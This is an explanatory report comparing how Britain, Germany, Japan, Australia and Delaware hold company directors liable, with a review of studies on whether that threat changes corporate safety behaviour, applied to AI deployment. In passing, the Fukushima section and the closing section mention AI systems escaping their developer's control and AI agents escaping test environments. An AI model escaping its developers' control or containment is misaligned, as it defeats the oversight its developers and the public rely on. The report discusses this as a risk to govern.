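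Britain has a separate system for banks and insurers, in which regulators approve senior managers and hold each one responsible for a defined area. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed, and many customers could not use their accounts for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to check that the supplier was ready. The case did not involve AI, but the same question of whether a manager had taken reasonable steps would arise if a bank launched a customer chatbot bought from another company.

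Britain has no general law on AI, and its financial regulators have said existing rules are enough. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects senior managers to have about AI. Directors who use AI themselves must still exercise independent judgment under section 173 of the Companies Act. Bell notes that Lloyds Banking Group began using an AI tool in its boardroom in April 2026.

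### Germany: managers must prove they were careful

Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Section 93 of the Stock Corporation Act requires members of the management board to act with the care of a prudent and conscientious manager, and section 116 applies a similar standard to the supervisory board.

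Since 2005 section 93 has had its own business judgment rule. A manager does not breach the duty by making a business decision that he or she could reasonably believe was based on adequate information and good for the company. German courts don't treat obeying the law as a business decision, so the rule doesn't protect a manager who knowingly sells an illegal AI product, expecting the profits to exceed the fine. If the law is unclear, a manager can rely on advice from an independent expert who has seen all the facts, provided the manager checks that the advice makes sense.

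When a German company sues its managers, they must prove that they were careful. The company only has to show a loss and conduct that could have been a breach. In a suit over the dosing assistant, a manager who said she had read the test results would need minutes or emails to show it, and would probably lose without them. The rule can be harsh on former managers, who no longer control the company's files.

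In Germany, the supervisory board brings the company's claims against its managers. Under a 1997 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, the board must investigate whether the company has a claim. If the claim will probably succeed, the board must normally pursue it, unless the company has weighty reasons not to. Board members who fail to do so can be liable themselves. An impartial Delaware board, by contrast, is free to drop such a claim.

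But members of the supervisory board can have mixed motives, because a suit can expose their own failures. They chose the managers and may have missed the same warnings. Shareholders can do little if the board delays. Holders of 1% of the company, or of shares with a face value of €100,000, can ask a court for permission to sue, but only over dishonesty or a gross breach, and they rarely do. The company can't settle with a manager until three years after the claim arises, and then it needs the shareholders' approval.

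In 2013 a Munich court ordered Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, a former finance chief of the engineering group Siemens, to pay €15 million because the management board had not set up an effective system to prevent bribery. He later settled for €2.5 million. The ruling resembles a successful oversight claim, except that the company did not have to prove bad faith.

The other scandal was at Volkswagen, which had installed software that cheated emissions tests. The company's investigators concluded that the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, had not cleared up the matter promptly after warnings in July 2015. In 2021 he agreed to pay €11.2 million, three other managers €6.6 million between them, and insurers €270 million. The managers' share was about 6% of the total, compared with nothing at Meta. In September 2025 the Federal Court of Justice partly upheld a shareholder challenge to the way the company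 had won approval for the settlement.

Germany also limits how much insurance can protect managers. If a company insures its management board, each member must bear at least 10% of any loss. The policy may cap that share, but at no less than one and a half times the member's fixed annual pay. A manager who earns a fixed €1 million and causes a €50 million loss would owe €5 million, but the lowest permitted cap would reduce that to €1.5 million. The rule keeps f above zero in the formula for a director's expected cost.

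Managers can buy their own insurance for the deductible, and the rule doesn't apply to the supervisory board. It would also have almost no effect on a founder with a token salary. Mark Zuckerberg's salary at Meta is $1 a year, so a German-style cap could limit his deductible to $1.50.

German guidance on AI has mostly been about how managers inform themselves. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) argues that AI heightens directors' duty to gather information before they decide. In December 2025 the financial regulator BaFin published guidance on the technology risks that AI creates for banks and insurers.

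### EU laws that name managers

Directors normally owe their duties to the company, but some newer EU laws give managers tasks directly. The NIS2 directive of 2022 covers cybersecurity at medium and large organisations in fields such as energy, transport, health and digital services. Under Article 20, managers must approve the organisation's security measures, oversee how staff carry them out and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold managers liable for failures. At the most important organisations, authorities can seek to ban the chief executive temporarily from management as a last resort.

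Germany put the directive into effect in December 2025. Managers who neglect these tasks and cause a loss must compensate their company under ordinary company law, including section 93.

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent. Its duties and fines apply to the companies that develop or use AI. Its closest provision requires developers of high-risk systems to set out in writing what their managers and other staff are responsible for. In Germany the Act can still cost managers money, because section 93 doesn't protect them if they let the company break the law. Volkswagen's managers would face that risk, but the liability of managers at companies incorporated elsewhere depends on local company law.

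Whether NIS2 applied to harm involving a hospital's dosing assistant would therefore depend on the cause. If hackers altered the software and the hospital's managers had never approved any security measures, the managers would have neglected a task that the law gives them personally. NIS2 would not apply if the software recommended the wrong dose without any tampering.

### Japan: one share, and a $97 billion award

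Japanese directors owe their company the care of a good manager. The courts have developed their own version of the business judgment rule and usually accept a decision unless it, or the process behind it, was markedly unreasonable.

Suing directors is unusually easy in Japan. Anyone who has held a single share in a listed company for six months can ask it to sue its directors, and can sue on the company's behalf if it doesn't do so within 60 days. The court fee is ¥13,000 (less than $100), whatever the size of the claim. The shareholder doesn't need to show that the directors are biased or acted in bad faith. By contrast, an investor would need about $53 billion of stock to bring such a suit against SpaceX's directors.

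The most important case concerns Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant, cut power to the cooling systems and led to three meltdowns. A government panel had warned in 2002 that a large earthquake could strike off that coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used the panel's assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, while the main buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. An executive then asked an engineering society to study the method, and the company built no new defences while it waited.

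More than 40 shareholders sued five former TEPCO executives in 2012, asking for ¥22 trillion, according to MarketBeat. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.32 trillion ($97 billion), which Fortune (2022) calls the largest award ever in a Japanese civil suit. The court called the government's warning "scientifically credible", according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). TEPCO could have made key rooms watertight in about two years and had already done so in parts of the plant, The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports. The fifth executive had joined the board too late for that work to be finished in time.

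The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on June 6, 2025. It held that the executives could not have been expected to foresee a tsunami of that size from the evidence they had. According to Taipei Times (2025), the shareholders had argued that listening to the research would have led to simple precautions, such as putting an emergency power source on higher ground. Their lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, said the ruling meant that nobody could be liable for neglecting safety, since scientists still can't predict earthquakes and tsunamis. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. Three months earlier, that court had upheld the acquittal of two of the executives on criminal charges, according to CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*.

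This is probably the closest any of these countries has come to a case about an AI catastrophe. Credible experts warned of a disaster that had not happened in living memory, using methods that others disputed. Warnings that an AI system might escape its developer's control are similar. If directors need not act until the evidence is strong, they may never have to act on this kind of risk.

The district court's approach suits such risks better because the court asked what precautions were available. Watertight doors would have cost TEPCO little compared with closing the plant, so a fairly weak warning might have justified them. Similarly, an AI developer's directors could pay for round-the-clock monitoring of tests in response to a warning too weak to justify cancelling a model. The objection is that a judge who knows about the disaster will overestimate how cheap and obvious the missed precautions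 were.

The size of the award added little deterrence. An equal share would have been about $24 billion per executive, and none of them could have paid more than a tiny fraction of that. An executive with $5 million in savings loses as much from a $10 million judgment as from one for $97 billion. The chance of losing in court could deter directors, but the High Court has reduced that chance for rare disasters.

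Japan also lets injured people sue directors personally. Under Article 429 of the Companies Act, directors must compensate outsiders harmed by their gross negligence or worse in the job. Creditors of failed companies often use this provision, but others have too. In 2011 the Osaka High Court upheld an award of about ¥79 million against a restaurant company and its directors over the death of an overworked employee. The parents of a child harmed by the dosing assistant could therefore sue the directors who approved it, but they would have to prove gross negligence. Delaware law would not let them sue the directors for breaching their duties.

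Other rules reduce the threat of liability. Directors can legally be insured, and a company can agree in advance to cap its outside directors' liability to it for ordinary carelessness at as little as two years' pay. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties for companies that misuse AI. In its guidelines for business, the government asks senior managers to lead on AI governance, but the guidelines are voluntary.

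### Which system pushes hardest?

The table compares the four countries with Delaware. Delaware's duty of oversight covers a board's reporting system, and the US law firm Goodwin (2026) advises boards to also treat the AI tools they use themselves as part of that system.

| | Standard of care | Who can enforce it | How often | What a director can lose | AI cases or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
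| Australia | Ordinary negligence | ASIC; shareholders with a court's permission | ASIC sues regularly and often loses | Fines, damages and a ban from managing companies | Lee's remarks on AI summaries; ASIC advice to set a policy |
| Britain | Ordinary negligence, stricter for experts | Shareholders with a court's permission; liquidators; financial regulators | Rarely at solvent companies | Damages after a failure; bans; fines in finance | No general AI law; existing finance rules apply |
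| Germany | Ordinary negligence, and managers must prove they were careful | The supervisory board, which must normally pursue good claims | Mostly after large scandals or a manager's departure | Damages, including an insurance deductible | BaFin guidance for banks and insurers |
| Japan | Ordinary negligence, with deference to business decisions | Anyone with one share for six months; injured outsiders for gross negligence | Suits are easy to bring, large awards rare | Damages, which companies can limit for outside directors | Voluntary guidelines for managers |
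| Delaware | Gross negligence, which charters excuse; bad faith for oversight | Shareholders, if the board can't judge impartially | Suits are common, personal payments very rare | Mostly time and reputation, since insurers pay | No final ruling on an AI oversight claim by June 2026 |

Australia's system gives directors the strongest incentive because it depends least on the company. A board can't stop ASIC from acting, and insurance can't protect a director from a ban. The executives who usually decide when to release an AI system face the same threat. The system's main weakness is delay. The events at Star began in 2016, and the appeals were still ahead ten years later, a long time for a technology that changes every few months.

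Of the four countries, Germany would give managers the strongest incentive to deploy AI safely if its supervisory boards always did what the law requires. German managers have to keep evidence that they were careful, which gives them a reason to ask for test results before a launch. But a claim against them is possible only if the company has lost money and its board is willing to sue, so harm to outsiders that costs the company little may never lead to one.

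Japan's rules would be useful after an AI disaster that injured people, because the victims could sue the directors. But the victims would have to show gross negligence, and since the TEPCO reversal directors have less reason to fear a suit over a danger that experts still dispute.

In finance, Britain's system may create a stronger incentive than any of these, because a named manager is responsible for a launch before anything goes wrong. Abarca's fine was small, but the regulator only had to show that he hadn't checked properly, not that he had hidden anything or that shareholders had lost money.

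## Is there evidence that the threat of liability changes what companies do?

There is some evidence that the threat of liability changes what companies do, but little of it concerns directors and almost none concerns AI. The most relevant study found fewer workplace injuries after a court ruled that executives owe the same duties as directors. Studies of lawsuits against directors contradict each other.

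Liability could make a board ask for more reports, make the company spend more on safety, or reduce accidents, but one of these can happen without the others. For example, Boeing's directors received regular safety reports after their 2021 settlement, and workers still left four bolts out of a door plug.

### When states made suits harder

Careless companies attract more shareholder suits, so comparing companies that are sued with companies that aren't reveals little about deterrence. Researchers instead look for a law that changed the threat for some companies and not for others. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 US states adopted **universal demand laws**, which require shareholders to ask the board to sue before they bring any derivative suit themselves. Delaware, by contrast, makes an exception when the board could not judge the request impartially.

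Economists study these laws with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose companies in states that adopt the law cut safety spending from $100 to $95 per worker, while companies elsewhere raise it from $100 to $103. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two changes, a cut of $8 per worker. The estimate is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Because states adopted the laws in different years, a single recession is unlikely to explain the whole result.

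The best-known of these studies, by the finance scholar Ian Appel, found that after the laws passed, companies performed worse and added defences against their shareholders, such as staggered boards, where only some directors face election each year. *Shareholder litigation and carbon emissions* (Treepongkaruna, Boonlert-U-Thai and colleagues, 2025) summarises this and other findings. After the laws passed, insiders made more money trading their own companies' shares, and lenders charged companies more. But companies also invested more in research and made better acquisitions.

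Managers also seem to have taken more risks. Li (2021), in *Litigation Risk And Employment*, found that companies hired more people after the laws passed, partly for this reason, and that they hired more than was efficient. The effect on share prices is disputed. A study by Nguyen, Phan and Lee, described in National Law Review's *Does Requiring Shareholder Demand Increase Firm Value?*, found that companies became more valuable, which is hard to reconcile with Appel's result.

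The findings about outsiders conflict too:

- Freund, Nguyen and Phan (2023), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that companies' social responsibility scores fell when shareholders' rights to sue became weaker.
- Park, Lange and Jeon (2025), in *How shareholder litigation risk influences firm orientation toward stakeholders*, found that companies did more for stakeholders, such as employees and communities, after the laws passed.
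- Treepongkaruna and colleagues found that carbon emissions fell by 19%.

A manager who no longer fears a suit may neglect safety, or may feel free to spend shareholders' money on other people. Derivative suits protect the company's money, so there is no strong reason to expect them to protect anyone else. Freund and colleagues also found that companies became more valuable as their scores fell, which suggests that investors had thought some of the spending wasteful.

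### Did the laws reduce suits at all?

A more basic problem is that universal demand laws may not have changed the threat of a suit much. In *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, Toynbee (2021) reports that she and three other accounting scholars collected derivative suits against US public companies from 1996 to 2015 and found no significant change in how often shareholders sued after a state adopted the law. Derivative suits were rare in those states before and after the laws.

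A shareholder whose request the board refuses can still sue by arguing that the refusal was improper, and some states don't enforce the requirement. The researchers also tested whether the laws affected accounting, disclosure, executive pay and governance. They found some effects at first, but these disappeared after small changes to the model, and several of these apparent effects had begun before the laws passed. More than 20 papers had relied on these laws by the time Toynbee wrote.

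Her criticism probably explains much of the conflict. If the laws barely affected the risk of being sued, the studies may be measuring the effects of other differences between the states, which could bias the results in any direction. But about ten of the 23 states had adopted their laws before 1996, so her sample can't show what happened to suits there.

Freund and colleagues' result is somewhat more reliable because they also used a 1999 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, which made securities class actions harder to bring. Plausibly Exogenous' *Shareholder Litigation* (2023) reports that class actions there fell by 43% while those elsewhere rose by 14%. So the threat of litigation did change, but the suits in question were over misleading statements. A social responsibility score also combines conduct with policies, disclosures and reputation, so a fall in the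 score does not necessarily mean that more people were hurt.

### Companies that chose Nevada

Nevada adopted lenient rules on directors' and officers' liability in 2001. In *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014), Michal Barzuza and David Smith found that companies incorporated there were 30% to 40% more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct.

However, the companies chose Nevada, and its protection may have attracted managers who cut corners. Barzuza and Smith thought this explained much of the gap, but also found some sign that the law itself made accounts less reliable. Donelson and Yust (2014) avoided part of this problem by comparing companies before and after the 2001 change, and found that Nevada companies lost value. Ofer Eldar (2018) found no such harm, and thought the law might benefit small companies, for which lawsuits are relatively expensive.

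These researchers disagree partly because Nevada companies are unusual. Many are small, and investors' opinions of them can change for reasons unrelated to the law. None of the three studies measured accidents or injuries. They support a fairly narrow worry about Texas's new law, that weaker liability attracts companies with careless bookkeeping or encourages it.

### Does more insurance go with more risk?

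Insurance should weaken the threat of a lawsuit, so companies with more cover might take more risks. This is hard to test in the US, where companies generally don't disclose how much directors' cover they buy, but many Canadian companies do. Lin, Officer and Zou (2011) used Canadian data to study takeovers and found that buyers with more cover paid higher prices, and their shares did worse when the deals became public.

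That fits the theory, but managers who expect to make a controversial acquisition also have a reason to buy more insurance first, so the planned acquisition may lead to the extra cover rather than the reverse. The researchers tried to correct for this, though no statistical correction can fully establish what managers were planning.

A poor takeover is also a very different risk from an unsafe product, because shareholders lose money when a company overpays, whereas patients bear much of the harm from a bad dosing assistant. Insurers could offset the effect by supervising their clients, but Baker and Griffith found in interviews that directors' insurers hardly did so.

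### Fewer injuries after a ruling about executives

The study most relevant to safety is about executives. In January 2009 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Gantler v. Stephens* that executives who don't sit on the board owe the same duties as directors. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) used official injury records to compare workplaces owned by companies incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces in the same industries owned by companies incorporated elsewhere.

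The injury rate at the Delaware companies' workplaces fell by about 8% to 11% relative to the others in the two years after the ruling. In a workplace with five injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, a 10% fall would mean one fewer injury a year for every 200 workers.

Several details suggest that the ruling caused the change. Injury rates in the two groups followed the same trend for the three years before the ruling and diverged a year after it. They fell more at companies where none of the finance, legal, risk and compliance chiefs sat on the board, since the ruling changed the position of all of them. They also fell more where those executives were powerful, measured by their pay relative to the chief executive's, and where the company already had a risk management system. They fell less at companies that were short of money.

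The study has weaknesses. The ruling came during the financial crisis, which could have affected the two groups differently, although Shen and colleagues found no significant difference in profits, share returns or employment growth. The injury data end in 2011, so nobody can tell whether the improvement lasted. Employers keep these records themselves, and an executive who fears a lawsuit has a reason to underreport injuries.

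The ruling's effect is also a little surprising, because a shareholder who wanted to sue an executive still had to get past the board. Executives may have reacted more to what their lawyers told them about the ruling than to the real odds of being sued. If so, the deterrent could fade once they learned how rarely anyone sued. Shiman's account of oversight claims suggests the same might happen with directors.

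Executives decide on most AI releases, so the result is encouraging. But workplace injuries are common, companies must record them, and detailed safety rules specify what managers should fix. The company that sells the dosing assistant might never hear about most of its wrong suggestions. The result probably applies best to AI failures that someone is required to record.

Gong, Guo and Wang (2023) studied the same subject for directors, but they relied on universal demand laws, so Toynbee's doubts apply to their work too.

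### When the company itself has to pay

There is stronger evidence that companies respond when they are liable to outsiders. Akey and Appel (2020) studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies better protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Those subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5.9%. The cause seems to have been lower spending on pollution controls, since production did not increase enough to explain it.

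Suits against one company can also change how its competitors behave. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that after an environmental suit, other companies in the same industry cut their toxic releases by 16.9%, partly by installing new pollution controls. The cuts were largest at companies that had polluted most and after suits that alleged harm to people's health. They were also expensive, lowering return on assets, a measure of profit, by an average of 1.5 percentage points (for example, from 6% to 4.5%).

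These two studies cover both safety spending and the harm itself, which few of the others do. The defendants were companies, though, and the effect did not depend on directors losing anything themselves, because a board that wants to protect profits will take precautions against expensive suits. Directors' personal liability might add to that pressure, but neither study can show how much.

### More boards say they oversee AI

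The number of large US companies that tell shareholders their board oversees AI has grown quickly since 2023. The main counts come from firms that advise shareholders or boards. *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season* (JD Supra) reports figures from ISS, which advises investors on how to vote. *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (Niemann, 2025) covers the Fortune 100 for the accounting firm EY. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and Soro, 2026) reports figures from ISS's rival Glass Lewis, including some for the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 of the largest US listed companies.

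| Companies | What they disclosed | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | AI as an issue the board oversees | 3.2% (2023) | Over 20% (2025) | JD Supra |
| Fortune 100 | A board committee responsible for AI | 11% (2024) | 40% (2025) | Niemann |
| Fortune 100 | AI as part of the board's oversight of risk | 16% (2024) | 48% (2025) | Niemann |
| Russell 1000 | An AI policy | About 15% (2025) | About 21% (2026) | Castro and colleagues |
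| Large companies in continental Europe | An AI policy | About 20% (2025) | Over 50% (2026) | Castro and colleagues |

Smaller companies are far behind larger ones in disclosing board oversight of AI. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that 245 of 3,048 US companies, or 8%, disclosed it in January 2026.

These counts depend heavily on which companies the researchers included and what wording they accepted. Wenger's figure for the S&P 100 in 2025 was 54%, more than double ISS's figure for the S&P 500 that year. The rise is more reliable than any single figure, since each firm presumably counted in much the same way each year.

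These are also counts of what companies wrote. Niemann found that 44% of Fortune 100 companies mentioned AI in their descriptions of directors' qualifications, up from 26% a year earlier. Most of the companies that added AI experience to directors' biographies did so for people already on the board, so a company can appear to have gained an AI expert just by editing a director's biography.

### Is liability the reason?

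These counts cannot show why companies made the change, and several other explanations fit at least as well. One is investor demand. In a 2024 Glass Lewis survey, 65% of US investors said that companies should clearly disclose the board's role in overseeing AI, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices* (2026). Another is the influence of regulators and standards. In a Conference Board survey of 130 executives at large companies, described in Morrison's *AI Governance* (2026), respondents most often said they followed the US government's voluntary AI risk framework (70%), the EU's AI Act (53%) and state rules (51%).

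ISS found that about three-quarters of the companies disclosing board oversight of AI were in five sectors, led by industrial and technology companies, and suggested that boards were responding to how much their businesses depended on AI. Fear of liability could produce a similar pattern, because companies that depend more on AI also have more to be sued over.

Legal liability worries executives, though less than some other dangers. In the Conference Board survey that Morrison describes, it came third among their concerns about AI, behind cybersecurity and privacy. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, which covered about 600 US directors, the biggest worry was cybersecurity, privacy and intellectual property (69%), followed by large investments without clear returns (44%) and relying too much on AI's output (35%). Legal liability overlaps with cybersecurity and privacy, since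 companies fear data breaches partly because people sue over them. Executives who worry about legal liability usually mean the company's liability rather than their own.

The timing doesn't point to directors' liability either. In 2025, Delaware and Texas made it harder to sue directors, yet Fortune 100 companies nearly quadrupled their use of committees to oversee AI. Shareholders in Europe seldom sue directors, but around seven in ten large European companies disclosed board oversight of AI in 2026. Those companies do, however, have to comply with the AI Act.

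The comparison with Europe is imperfect because a US company may oversee AI but choose not to say so publicly. A Microsoft shareholder used the company's statement about board oversight against its directors. Liability might therefore increase reporting inside a company while reducing what it tells the public, and the counts would miss the increase in internal reporting.

Lawyers use the threat of liability to persuade boards. In Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap*, lawyers at Alston & Bird cite growing litigation risk as a reason for directors to supervise AI more closely. Such advice probably has some effect, but there is no measure of how many boards act on it, or of how many only keep better minutes of their meetings.

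### Policies that deadlines override

EY's surveys suggest that companies have been quicker to adopt AI policies than to become more cautious. In its March 2026 poll of technology executives, 85% put releasing products quickly ahead of exhaustive checks on their AI, and 52% of AI projects within departments ran without formal approval or oversight (EY, 2026).

The later *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these companies, 98% had a formal AI policy, but 47% admitted that someone had bypassed their governance process to meet a deadline. AI incidents had already caused material negative effects at 36%, and 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.

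In the same survey, 92% of companies that formally reviewed AI systems before deployment found problems, and the reviews changed some deployment decisions. A board that insists on such reviews can probably make its company's AI safer. But companies that hold these reviews may be more careful in other ways, and the survey does not connect the reviews to directors' fear of being sued.

### Has any company held back AI because directors feared a suit?

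In the best-known delays, Anthropic said it was postponing pretraining to improve security and alignment, and OpenAI said it had paused training until it had more safeguards. Neither company gave its directors' own liability as a reason.

A company that held back a product because its directors feared being sued would be unlikely to say so. The admission would make the directors look selfish and give the next plaintiff a useful quotation. Lawyers' advice to a board is normally confidential, so even a lawsuit might not reveal the reason. The lack of public examples is therefore only weak evidence that this never happens, but it also means nobody can rely on the effect.

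### What a convincing study of AI would need

A good study would start with a change in directors' liability that companies did not choose, such as the stronger business judgment rule that Texas's 2025 act applied to every listed company already incorporated there. The minimum shareholding for derivative suits would be less suitable, because each company decides whether to adopt it. Researchers could compare the Texas companies with similar ones incorporated elsewhere. Product and AI safety laws mostly depend on where a company does business, so both groups would face largely the same ones.

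The researchers would first have to show that the act changed the number of suits or what directors believed about them, which the universal demand studies mostly assumed. They would also need several years of earlier data to check that the two groups had been on the same trend. This is a serious problem because many companies had barely begun using generative AI before 2025.

They should then measure reporting, spending and accidents separately. Board minutes could show how often directors discussed AI, and budgets how much the company spent on testing. Accidents are the hardest to measure because they are rare. Suppose 5% of companies have a serious AI incident each year, and stronger liability would cut that to 4.5%. By the standard formula, a simple comparison would need about 28,000 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about nine times as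 many as ISS counted in its whole review.

Researchers could get around this by putting the same 1,000 questions, including some about recalled products or refunds, to the customer chatbots of companies in both groups and counting the harmful answers. If chatbots failed 5% of the time on average, and companies typically differed from that average by three percentage points, about 600 companies in each group would be enough to detect the same fall to 4.5%. This test would also avoid relying on companies to report their own failures, which they might do less often if they feared being sued.

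Catastrophes are too rare to count and too dangerous to provoke in a test, so researchers could not use them to measure whether liability makes companies safer. The closest substitute is to count near misses, such as AI agents escaping from a test environment. Researchers would depend on companies to disclose these, so a fall in the number could mean either that companies had become safer or that they were disclosing less on their lawyers' advice.
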